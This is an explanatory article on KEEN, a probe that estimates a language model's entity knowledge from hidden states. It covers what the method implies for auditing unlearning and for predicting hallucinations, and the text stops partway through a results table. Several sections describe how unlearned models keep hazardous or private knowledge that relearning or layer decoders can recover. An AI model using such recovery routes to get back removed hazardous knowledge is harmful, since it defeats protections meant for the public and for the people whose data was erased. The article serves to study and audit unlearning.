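# What Daniela Gottesman's research on locating knowledge in language models implies for unlearning and AI transparency

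## How a model's knowledge of a named thing can be read before it answers

Daniela Gottesman is a researcher at Tel Aviv University who studies how language models store and recall facts. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024), she and her colleague Mor Geva introduced KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), a method for estimating how much a model knows about an entity from how the model processes the entity's name alone. An entity is a named thing, such as a person, place, film or football club. She also co-wrote *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which traced how models handle questions that need two facts in a row, and *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2026), which released a training corpus with its mentions of entities marked.

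A model's output can differ from the knowledge stored in it, which matters for safety. Developers sometimes try to remove private or hazardous information from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, but a model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain the information. Models also generate false statements about subjects they have learned little about. A developer or regulator may want to find out which subjects a model has learned in depth without asking it thousands of questions. Examining the model's internal state could in principle help with all of this, but Gottesman's papers propose only some of these uses.

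### Layers, hidden states and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, for instance, splits "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 48). The list at a given layer and position is a hidden state. Each layer updates it by adding two things:

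h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + a(ℓ, i) + m(ℓ, i)

Here h(ℓ, i) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position i. The term a comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier positions. The term m comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

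Hidden states exist only while the model is processing a particular text, unlike weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every text.

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a model's hidden states to estimate some property. They collect hidden states for many inputs where they have already measured that property, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest, without changing the model. If a simple probe does well on new inputs, the hidden states carry information about the property in an accessible form, though the model may not use that information.

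### Why the last token of a name

These models attend only to the current token and earlier ones. At "ap" in "Napoleon", the model has no access to "oleon", so the last token of a name is the first position where the whole name is available.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that the hidden state at the last token of a name plays a large part in recalling a fact. They gave GPT2-XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its hidden states. They then ran the same prompts with random noise added to the tokens of the name, which usually made the model answer wrongly. Finally, they repeated the noisy runs, restoring one original hidden state at a time, and measured how much the right answer's probability recovered. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average.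 Restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of the name in layer 15, raised it by 8.7 points. Most of that effect came through the MLPs.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) then examined what the state contains. The researchers translated hidden states into scores over the model's vocabulary and looked at the highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark" in GPT-2. For "Joe Montana", they included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired" in GPT-J, a slightly later model. The researchers also counted how many of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last token of the name, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the name's raw token lists, before any layer had acted on them, gave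 only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

Switching off the early MLPs at that position in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. So the early MLPs add associated facts to the name's hidden state, and attention in higher layers extracts whichever fact the prompt requires.

When the question comes after the name, the hidden state at the name cannot depend on the question, because the model cannot attend to later tokens. The model gathers facts about Joe Montana before it processes the question, so its knowledge of him can be read before it answers. However, Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly. They did not examine whether the hidden state differs for an entity the model has little knowledge of, and KEEN depends on such a difference.

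### Reading knowledge and locating it

KEEN reads a model's hidden states but doesn't identify which weights produced them, so it doesn't show where the model stores its facts.

Other researchers do edit the weights. Meng and colleagues changed one matrix in one MLP layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris, and they used their tracing results to choose the layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether that kind of tracing shows where to edit. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised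 this to 94.8%.

Even a method designed to localise facts gave almost no guidance on which weights to change, so we should not expect any from a KEEN score, which is not designed to localise them. Someone who wants to delete a fact could at most use the score to examine the model before and after the deletion.

### How KEEN works

Gottesman and Geva compute the score for an entity as follows.

1. They insert the name into the prompt "This document describes [s]", where [s] is the entity. The lead-in keeps the name away from the start of the text, because the first position tends to carry distortions of its own.
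2. They run the model once and take the hidden states at the last token of the name from three consecutive layers, centred three quarters of the way up. In GPT2-XL these are layers 35, 36 and 37.
3. They rescale every number in these lists to lie between 0 and 1. For each coordinate, the entity with the lowest value in the comparison set gets 0 and the entity with the highest gets 1.
4. They average the three rescaled lists into one, called z.
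5. They apply the probe, f(z) = σ(θ·z).

The probe has a learned weight for each number in z, and θ is the list of those weights. The product θ·z is the sum of each number times its weight. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts that sum to a score between 0 and 1. Gottesman and Geva also tried probes without the sigmoid, but those gave most inputs scores close to 0.5.

Training fits the weights θ to the model's measured accuracy. For example, Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, answered 12 questions about George Washington, including "In what city was George Washington born?" and "Who is the father of George Washington?". It got 8 right, so his QA accuracy, the share of questions about one entity that the model answers correctly, is 0.67. This is the target for his z. The sigmoid returns 0.67 when the weighted sum is about 0.7. If the probe returned 0.55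 instead, the squared error would be (0.67 − 0.55)², or about 0.014. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average squared error across all the training entities.

A score of 0.67 therefore means that the model should get about two thirds of the questions right. "Knowledge" here means recall of short, database-style facts, such as a film's genre or director, a person's birthplace or occupation, or the league a club plays in. The questions were generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using 42 handwritten templates. Questions about genre apply to 1,979 of the entities, while questions about editor apply to only 12. No template covers the battles that Washington fought or the policies he pursued. The grading is fairly lenient, since the model gets credit if its answer to at least one wording of a question contains any accepted form of the right name.

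### The question-answering test

The full test covered 3,472 entities, with about 5.3 questions each. Gottesman and Geva split the entities into 2,223 for training the probe, 555 for choosing settings and 694 for the final test, so no entity in the final test had been used in training.

They compared KEEN with three alternatives. One was the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page, a measure of its fame. The other two were probes of the same form as KEEN, one trained on what the last layer's attention adds at the end of the name and the other on what its MLP adds. The table gives the correlation (Pearson's r) between each method's score and the model's QA accuracy. Pearson's r is 1 when two quantities rise together exactly along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

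| Model | Page views | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | KEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

KEEN's correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 mean that a straight-line relation accounts for about 34 to 46% (the square of the correlation) of the variation in accuracy between entities. That is a real signal, given that the only input is a name, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. KEEN's mean squared error is between 0.041 and 0.064 depending on the model, so its typical error is 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is accurate enough to sort a long list of entities roughly by how well a model knows them, but it is a weak basis for a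 decision about any one of them.

Part of the error comes from measuring accuracy with only five questions per entity. If a model had an even chance on each of five independent questions, luck alone would shift the result by about 0.22 in either direction. No probe could predict this random variation, so the correlations probably understate how well KEEN tracks a model's underlying knowledge.

KEEN's lead over attention outputs is small, between 0.04 and 0.08. It appears in all six models, which is some evidence that it is real, but Gottesman and Geva report significance tests only for each correlation, not for the gaps between methods. On Pythia 12B, the attention probe had a lower squared error than KEEN, 0.051 against 0.056. KEEN's choice of depth also doesn't seem critical. When they trained probes on the last three layers instead, using a variant of KEEN that first translates hidden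 states into vocabulary scores, the correlations were nearly the same as before, at 0.64 for Pythia 12B and 0.63 for LLaMA2 7B. Early layers did clearly worse. Information about how well a model knows an entity seems to be available in several places once the model has processed the name, and KEEN is a good way to read it, though not the only good one.

The comparison with page views looks far more one-sided, since fame accounts for only 6 to 10% of the variation. However, the paper describes using raw view counts, which are heavily skewed because a few pages get enormous numbers of views, and Pearson's r handles skewed data badly. Fame might well have accounted for more of the variation if the views had been put on a logarithmic scale.

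KEEN also tends to score poorly known entities too high and well known ones too low, so its scores bunch towards the middle. Some of this would happen with any predictor trained on squared error when its information is incomplete. Entities with accuracies between 0 and 0.5 generally scored between 0.1 and 0.5, which matters if a low score is to be used as evidence that a model knows nothing about an entity.

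The method takes little compute. Training a probe took between one minute and half an hour, and a trained probe can score a new entity after a single pass through the model. Gottesman and Geva estimate that asking the model the questions would take 5.3 to 27 times as long. A trained probe also needs no answer key, so it can score entities that no database covers.

### What the score leaves out

Gottesman and Geva acknowledge several limits. KEEN gives one score per entity, so it might estimate that a model will be 55% accurate about Napoleon, but it cannot show whether the model can correctly name the military academy he attended. It applies only to entities, so it cannot be used for a question like how exercise affects mental health. It assumes that someone has already identified the names in the text, which adds work in practice. They tested it only on transformers, the design described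 above, though they expect it to work on some other designs.

The lack of detail about individual facts is probably the most serious of these limitations for safety work, which often concerns a single fact, such as a home address, about someone who is otherwise well known.

KEEN also has a practical limit, because it needs access to hidden states, which companies do not normally give outsiders for their closed models. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, raise this objection to all methods that look inside the model. Their alternative uses a separate text-embedding model to predict which facts a model knows. Its accuracy was up to about 90%, but it did no better than chance on the one 70-billion-parameter Llama model they tried.

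### Does it hold for newer models?

The KEEN experiments used old models. GPT2-XL dates from 2019 and the others from 2023, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. The main results exclude a seventh model, Vicuna 7B, because it answered poorly and behaved inconsistently. No one seems to have published a replication of KEEN itself on a model from 2025 or 2026, so its correlations may not hold for current systems, though several later studies address parts of the idea.

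The best support for the premise comes from Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, who worked mainly with OLMo 3 7B, an open model from 2025. Earlier work had shown that a simple linear formula, applied to the hidden state at the last token of a name, can often reproduce the model's own answer to a given type of question. On OLMo 3 this succeeds 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% of the time for a person's father. Rohweder and colleagues tested whether such differences can be predicted without reference to the type of question. They estimated what the model was ready to output about each entity after the neutral prompt "{} is known for", and checked how highly the model's eventual answer ranked in that estimate. Across 28 types of question, this ranking correlated with the success of the linear formulas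 at 0.74. So the name's hidden state still carries retrievable facts in a newer model. But the study measures agreement with the model's own answers, right or wrong, and does not estimate how much the model knows. A single score per entity can also hide large differences between types of question, such as the one between capitals and fathers.

Other researchers have looked for a simpler signal, whether a model recognises a name at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal directions that indicate whether it does. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, trained probes at the last token of a name to separate real entities from invented ones with similar-sounding names. In models above 2 billion parameters, the probes scored over 90% on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen real name above a randomly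 chosen invented one. They again used Pythia, because its training data is public and they could check which names occur in it. Telling a real cyclist from an invented one is easier than estimating how many facts a model has about him.

A third group of studies predicts whether a model will answer a single question correctly. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this using hidden states taken after the model had processed the question and before it began to answer. Their method worked in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which is encouraging for use on larger models. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, report a less encouraging result for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that can reason at length before it answers. On competition mathematics, the correlation between their probe's estimate and the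 model's actual success rate fell from 0.58 at the low reasoning setting to 0.40 at the high one. A model that works through a problem can reach answers that its initial hidden states did not indicate. The drop may be smaller for recalling facts, such as a birthplace, because that is a different kind of task from solving a maths problem, but nobody appears to have measured it with KEEN.

### What Gottesman and Geva proposed

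Gottesman and Geva suggest mostly everyday engineering uses for the scores. A developer could use an entity's score to decide whether to supply the model with retrieved documents, give it an outside tool, or have it decline the question. The scores could also reveal "holes" in a model's knowledge, which the developer could then fill with further training. Their paper includes related tests, such as how well the scores predict the accuracy of biographies that a model writes.

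The KEEN paper's list of uses does not include checking whether unlearning has worked or auditing a model for hazardous knowledge. Readers may infer both uses from the results. The inference about unlearning starts from an experiment in the same paper. After further training on one subject, a model gave worse answers about other subjects, but the KEEN scores for those other subjects hardly changed.

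## Testing whether unlearning removed knowledge or only silenced it

Training data contains private details about people, copyrighted text and information that could help someone build a weapon, and European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. Retraining a large model without the unwanted data would remove its influence, but doing so for every request costs too much, so developers alter the finished model instead. The retrained model is still the standard for unlearning, so the altered model should behave as if it had never been trained on the data.

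A wrong answer or a refusal doesn't show that a model meets this standard. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) applied a common unlearning method to a Llama 2 model that had learned a set of news articles. The model's score for reproducing the articles' wording fell from 56.3 to 0.3, then rose to 41.5 after brief fine-tuning on a small part of the same material. Some of that recovery could be new learning. But in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) gave unlearned models and a model that had never seen the data the same extra training, and the unlearned models regained the answers far faster than the other model learned them.

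### KEEN scores after fine-tuning

Gottesman and Geva tested whether KEEN scores change when a model's knowledge changes. They picked 20 entities from their test set and fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA2 7B for each one, using paragraphs from the entity's Wikipedia page. Each fine-tuning run adjusted less than 0.5% of the model's parameters. For each copy, they then scored the entity it was fine-tuned on and 256 others, using the probe they had trained on the original model.

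For the 20 target entities, QA accuracy rose by 0.16 on average and the KEEN score by 0.18, so the old probe detected the new knowledge. Accuracy fell for the other entities, which is a familiar side effect of fine-tuning. The paper describes their KEEN scores inconsistently, as tending to decrease in the introduction but as relatively constant in the section on the experiment.

If the scores stayed level, either KEEN had missed a real loss of knowledge, or the knowledge was still there and the model was failing to express it. To find out which, Gottesman and Geva used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one point of a computation into another to see how the output changes. They ran two tests on a model fine-tuned on passages about a man named Adil Shamoo, using 85 other entities for which the model's accuracy had dropped but the KEEN scores had not. Average accuracy had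 fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average KEEN score had gone from 0.46 to 0.49.

1. They gave the fine-tuned model a question, copied the hidden states of the entity's name from an intermediate layer (20, 21, 22 or 23) and inserted them at layer 30, the last but one. The name's hidden states thus bypassed most of the later layers. Accuracy rose by 0.24.
2. They copied the hidden states of the whole question from the same layers of the fine-tuned model and inserted them at layer 30 of the original model, which then finished the computation. Accuracy rose by 0.27.

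Both kinds of patching brought average accuracy to within about 0.03 of its original level. For an entity called "The Deep", accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.00 after fine-tuning, and either kind of patching returned it to 0.71. The KEEN score was 0.51 before fine-tuning and 0.52 after. Gottesman and Geva conclude that the fine-tuned model's later layers suppress information that its intermediate layers still carry.

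### How far this carries over to unlearning

The experiment only partly supports the inference that KEEN could check whether unlearning has worked.

The model forgot "The Deep" by accident while being trained on something else, and nothing in that training pushed it to remove the underlying facts. An unlearning method, by contrast, targets particular facts, and some methods deliberately change the hidden states that KEEN uses as input.

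The choice of entities also limits the result. Gottesman and Geva selected the 85 entities because their KEEN scores stayed level, so the level scores are not themselves a finding. It would have been useful to compare them with entities whose scores fell. If patching had restored just as much accuracy for those, a KEEN score would be little help in judging whether knowledge is recoverable. The paper's list of individual results includes one such entity, Maurice Le Boucher, despite the stated selection rule. His KEEN score fell from 0.32 to 0.14, yet patching raised accuracy from 0.14 to 0.29 in the first test and 0.43 in the second, compared with an original accuracy of 0.29. These differences amount to one or two questions, so they are only weak evidence against treating a lower score as proof of removal.

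The scoring was also generous. A patched answer counted as correct if any of the four layers produced it, which gave the model four chances instead of the usual one. For an entity called "Recovery", accuracy fell from 0.17 to 0.00 after fine-tuning, then rose to 0.67 in the second test, about four times its original level. Seven of the 18 entities listed scored higher in that test than they had before fine-tuning. The reported recovery to the original level is therefore partly a product of the scoring, though four chances can hardly explain a jump from 0.00 to 0.71. The experiment shows that a model can stop giving answers that its hidden states still support, but not how often this happens after deliberate unlearning.

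### Tests on unlearned models

Several groups have directly tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only silences it. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), Hong, Yu and colleagues translated weight vectors into vocabulary scores, a technique called vocabulary projection, to find "concept vectors" that each encode one concrete concept. Geva is a co-author, though Gottesman is not. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, contains hundreds of these vectors from two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely altered the vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Damaging the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made the models harder to attack. An earlier study, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), reached a similar result by restoring parts of unlearned models. According to Lee and colleagues'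 summary of that study, fine-tuning changed how strongly the final layers used their stored vectors but left the vectors intact.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, examined hidden states instead. They used TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, so a model can learn about them only from the benchmark. They trained one probe on the original model and one on the unlearned model to predict whether a question belonged to the data the model was supposed to forget, and they required the two probes' predictions to agree. The residual information is what both probes could still detect, measured in bits. One bit would settle a yes-or-no question with even odds.

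This shows whether a model still recognises the forgotten data, which is not the same as knowing the answers. Lee and colleagues come closer to the answers themselves. They compare three models: a full model that learned everything, a retrained model that never saw the data to be forgotten, and the unlearned model. First they copy the retrained model's hidden states at one layer into the full model, at the positions where it predicts the answer, and record how far the log-probability of the right answer drops. Then they do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states. The share of knowledge erased at that layer is

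erased share = drop with unlearned states / drop with retrained states

with the result kept between 0 and 1. If the two drops are equal, the unlearned model is as ignorant at that layer as one that never saw the data. If the second drop is zero, the knowledge is intact. The Unlearning Depth Score averages these shares, giving more weight to layers where the first drop was larger and ignoring those where it was 0.05 or less.

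In one example, the answer was "historical fiction" and the unlearned model had been trained to reply "I don't know". At layer 13, the retrained model's states lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's states lowered it by 0.299, so the erased share at that layer was 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, which means about four fifths of the knowledge was still usable.

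The score separated 30 models trained with the data from 30 trained without it with an AUROC of 0.971, the best of 20 measures compared. Lee and colleagues then applied it to 150 unlearned models covering eight methods. They suggest 0.77 as the threshold for calling knowledge erased, and only two of the eight models they picked as the best of each method exceed it. One model trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.076 overall, with 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and every other type. These tests used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and only the TOFU data, so the figures may not hold for large models or for knowledge acquired in ordinary pretraining.

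The next table compares the two audits. Forget quality is a conventional measure of how closely a model's outputs match those of a retrained one. The first two columns of figures come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the last from the 1-billion-parameter one, so only the ranking of the methods can be compared between them.

| Method | How it changes the model | Forget quality | Residual information (bits) | Unlearning Depth Score |
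|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Makes the unwanted text less likely | 0.55 | 0.41 | not tested |
| Gradient difference | Does the same while training on text to keep | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| NPO | Treats unwanted answers as examples to avoid | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | Simplifies NPO | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| RMU | Pushes hidden states towards a random direction | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
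| Retraining without the data | Starts again | 1.00 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The audits agree on the order of three methods and disagree about RMU. Reisizadeh and colleagues add to that disagreement. They trained a small decoder at each layer to generate the forgotten answers from the hidden states. On a question whose answer was the year 2005, a model unlearned with NPO replied "2004", while the decoder at layer 28 produced "2005". Across three benchmarks, most methods leaked more through their hidden layers than through their output. On a benchmark of hazardous biology, RMU, which looked best in the audit by Goel and colleagues, leaked substantially more than its multiple-choice results suggested.

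The tests measure different things, which probably explains much of the conflict. Goel and colleagues used linear probes on the final hidden layer to test only whether a question was in the forgotten set. A model could lose the signal those probes detect and still keep the answer in an earlier layer. A low residual score on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, but a high score on any well-controlled test is a good reason to reject a claim of removal.

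### Whether the test supplies the answer

A trained decoder might output answers it learned in its own training rather than answers it found in the model. Reisizadeh and colleagues guard against this by training on 80% of the questions and testing on the other 20%, which rules out simple memorising. However, the TOFU portion they used has 400 questions about 20 authors, so the decoder could have learned about an author from some questions and guessed the answers to others. Running the same decoders on a model retrained without the data would show how much guessing contributes, but they compare only the original and unlearned models.

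Goel and colleagues did include a retrained model. Its residual information was 0.002 to 0.003 bits, against 0.07 to 0.45 for the unlearned models, so their probes weren't creating the signal. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by training no decoder. They put the hidden states into the full model, which does know the answers. The retrained model's states lower the probability the full model gives to the right answer, and the score counts only layers where this happens, so it doesn't just reflect the full model's own knowledge.

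In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) took hidden states from a model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors and inserted them into a model that had never seen the relevant data. On its own, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens, since many are ordinary words that follow from the context. With the inserted states, it predicted all of them. This result is almost guaranteed when the states are inserted near the end of the network, because little computation remains. The more informative finding is that the point in the network where insertion began to work varied widely between answers. The experiment shows that a hidden state can carry an answer to a model that lacks it. It doesn't show that unlearned models retain such states, because the model that supplied them had not been through unlearning.

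A second objection is that a decoder may read information the model itself cannot use. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that if a model's final step ignores a certain direction in the hidden state, the information along that direction can be arbitrarily large without affecting the output. Such information may be harmless when people can only type questions to the model, but it matters more when outsiders can download the weights and fine-tune them. Goel and colleagues found that their residual measure correlated with the success of two known attacks at 0.45 to 0.71, depending on the attack and the model family, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard output-based measure. The objection applies less to patching, which counts information only if a model's own layers can turn it into the answer.

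Even retrained models differ from one another, so an auditor needs to know the normal range of variation. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrained ten models, though these were image classifiers rather than language models. On the forgotten class of images, the retrained models' hidden states had an average similarity of 0.80. Two unlearning methods that cut accuracy on that class to zero reached only 0.52 and 0.60. Yong and colleagues treat a result outside the normal range as a sign that unlearning failed, but they do not treat a result within it as proof of forgetting.

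None of these studies used KEEN. A developer could use it to score an entity before and after unlearning, and the evidence suggests that a score that stayed high would justify a closer look, but that a drop would be much harder to interpret. KEEN is a fixed formula fitted to the original model, and unlearning may change the hidden states so that the formula no longer reads them correctly. Something like this happened in the "historical fiction" example, where a test that read the hidden states by vocabulary projection, also a fixed formula, put the erased share at 0.801, while patching put it at 0.209. One score per entity could also miss the removal of a single fact, and hazardous know-how may belong to no entity at all. KEEN takes little compute and needs no retrained model, so it is more suitable for deciding where to look than for deciding whether unlearning succeeded.

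### Whether locating knowledge helps to remove it

If unlearning fails because it leaves the stored knowledge in place, finding that knowledge first should help. Geva's group has built two methods on this idea, again without Gottesman. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) introduces the first, PISCES, which is designed to erase a whole concept, such as Harry Potter. A single weight vector in an MLP layer often mixes several concepts, and one concept may be spread over many vectors. PISCES therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each vector as a combination of a few features. The method picks out the features whose vocabulary projections contain words related to the concept, reverses them in the vectors where they are strong and puts the edited vectors back into the model.

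On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, PISCES reduced accuracy on the erased concepts to 14.3% of its original level, about the same as the 15% reached by a rival method, ELM. But PISCES kept 84.1% of the accuracy on similar topics, while ELM kept only 53.9%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that PISCES was 28 to 38% more robust when they tried to teach the model the erased concepts again. Its main advantage was precision, which depended on the autoencoder having a clean feature for the concept.

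This doesn't contradict the negative result from Hase and colleagues, which concerned tracing hidden states. PISCES examines what the weights contain and edits them in all layers rather than in just one.

The second method, EMBER, comes from a suspicion that even this search was too narrow. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, point out that models also hold knowledge in their token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before any layer acts on it. EMBER breaks the embeddings into shared components, identifies those specific to the concept and subtracts them:

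new embedding = old embedding − δ × (sum of the concept's components)

where δ sets the strength of the edit. It changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for any concept and can be added to methods that edit the MLPs. Suslik and colleagues tested it on 18 concepts, using questions with four options, so that guessing gives 25%. After they fine-tuned the erased Llama 3.1 8B models on a few paragraphs about the concept, earlier methods were back at 70 to 76% accuracy. The combination of EMBER with an MLP edit from the same family was at 35%.

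EMBER's edits suppressed the concept more than random changes to the same embeddings did. Before any reteaching, EMBER alone left the Llama model with 45.8% accuracy on the concept, while adding random noise left it with 76.9%. The benefit was less consistent when the model had to write its own answers. Adding EMBER to the CRISP method raised accuracy on the erased concept from 4.8% to 10.8% on Llama and from 2.1% to 10.1% on Gemma, although the combination did much less damage to similar topics than CRISP alone. The researchers had tuned the settings for multiple choice, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

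In these results, knowledge is spread unevenly through the model. Removing particular vectors removes particular concepts, as Hong and colleagues found, but erasing a concept from the MLPs leaves enough in the embeddings to make it easy to relearn. The depth at which an answer forms also varies from fact to fact. Kim and colleagues used this in an unlearning method that chooses a layer for each answer token, and it worked better than using the best single layer for every token. On the hazardous-biology benchmark, their method lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0%. That was a larger drop than any of the five methods they compared it with achieved, but 37.0% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

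## Predicting false statements before the model writes them

A model that hallucinates often knows little about a subject but writes about it anyway, whereas unlearning can leave a model silent about things it still knows. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, and found that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question falsely than correctly. Newer models still hallucinate. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company then revised to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026).

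A KEEN score could help because it is available before the model writes its first word. A developer would choose a cut-off, say 0.3, and have the system score each name in an incoming request. If a name scored below the cut-off, the system could fetch documents about that subject or decline to answer, as Gottesman and Geva propose. It could also answer with a warning, though that use is an inference from their results. All three uses depend on low scores predicting false statements well.

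### The biography test

Gottesman and Geva tested this on longer texts using FActScore, which splits a model-written biography into short claims and calculates the share supported by the subject's Wikipedia page. Pythia 12B's text about George Washington yielded 35 claims and scored 0.74. The page supported the claim that he was a military man, but not that he studied at the College of William and Mary. FActScore is an imperfect measure of truth because true claims missing from the page lower the score. It also ignores omissions, so a short, cautious biography can score well.

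Gottesman and Geva trained new KEEN probes to predict FActScore and tested them on people who were not in the training data. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B, slightly higher than on question answering. The typical error was about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.20 for Vicuna.

On Vicuna, though, simpler methods did almost as well as KEEN. A probe on attention outputs reached 0.65, and so did a thresholded logarithm of page views, which Gottesman and Geva mention in a footnote. Raw page views reached only 0.37. KEEN did better than the logarithmic version in all their other tests, including question answering, so fame doesn't account for the results as a whole.

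The biography test may also have been smaller than the paper describes. A 20% test share of the 500-person dataset would be 100 people, but the reported p-value for Vicuna's correlation of 0.66, about 4 in a million, fits a sample of about 40. With 100 people, it would have been below one in a trillion. With 40, the 95% confidence interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.44 to 0.81, which is far too wide to rank KEEN above a rival at 0.65.

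Gottesman and Geva also applied the probes they had trained only on question answering to the biographies. Only one person appeared in both datasets. They give the correlations with FActScore as 0.60 to 0.62, although the variant that uses vocabulary scores reached only 0.57 on Pythia. This is probably the most useful result of the test, because it suggests that KEEN picks up something about the entity that holds across tasks. (The paper describes the transfer test as covering all 500 people, but the p-values for the probes again fit about 40.)

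The ranking of people transferred better than the scores. On Pythia, the typical error was 0.12 for the probe trained on biographies and 0.27 for the one trained on questions. A developer would therefore need a new cut-off for each kind of text.

### Cut-offs and refusals

Choosing a cut-off is hard because KEEN's scores bunch towards the middle. In the fine-tuning experiment, for example, LLaMA2 7B initially answered 86% of the questions about "Reds" correctly and 44% of those about "Beck", yet both had a KEEN score of 0.48. A cut-off of 0.40 would have flagged Charles V (score 0.33, accuracy 54%) but passed the song "A Whole New World" (score 0.45, accuracy 40%).

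Since each entity gets only one score, KEEN also gives no help in finding the false claims in a finished text.

Gottesman and Geva also compared KEEN scores with how often Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B hedged. For each entity, they measured the share of replies that contained one of 12 phrases, such as "I don't know" or "clarify your question". KEEN scores fell as this share rose, and the researchers suggest that models may hedge based on internal features similar to those the probe uses. But the correlation is partly due to how accuracy was scored, because a hedged reply rarely contains the right name and so usually counts as wrong in the accuracy figures that the probe learns to predict.

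The hedging result also makes hallucinations harder to predict, because a low score can precede either a false statement or an honest refusal, and only the false statement is a hallucination. In Artificial Analysis's standings from September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, although it is a very small model that presumably knows much less than the leading ones. How much a model knows is separate from how readily it guesses, and KEEN estimates only how much it knows.

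### Predicting a single answer

A probe that reads a whole question can be more specific than one that reads only a name. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. They averaged these states separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly, and used the difference between the averages as a direction:

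w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

Here h is the hidden state for a new question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score means a correct answer is more likely. The method needs little data, since 2,560 trivia questions worked as well as 48,540.

The researchers learned the direction from trivia questions and then tested it on other subjects, such as which country a city is in or which country won an Olympic event. For comparison, they trained a predictor that used only an OpenAI text embedding of the question, not the answering model's hidden states. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong.

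| Model | Trivia, outside | Trivia, internal | Cities, outside | Cities, internal | Medals, outside | Medals, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
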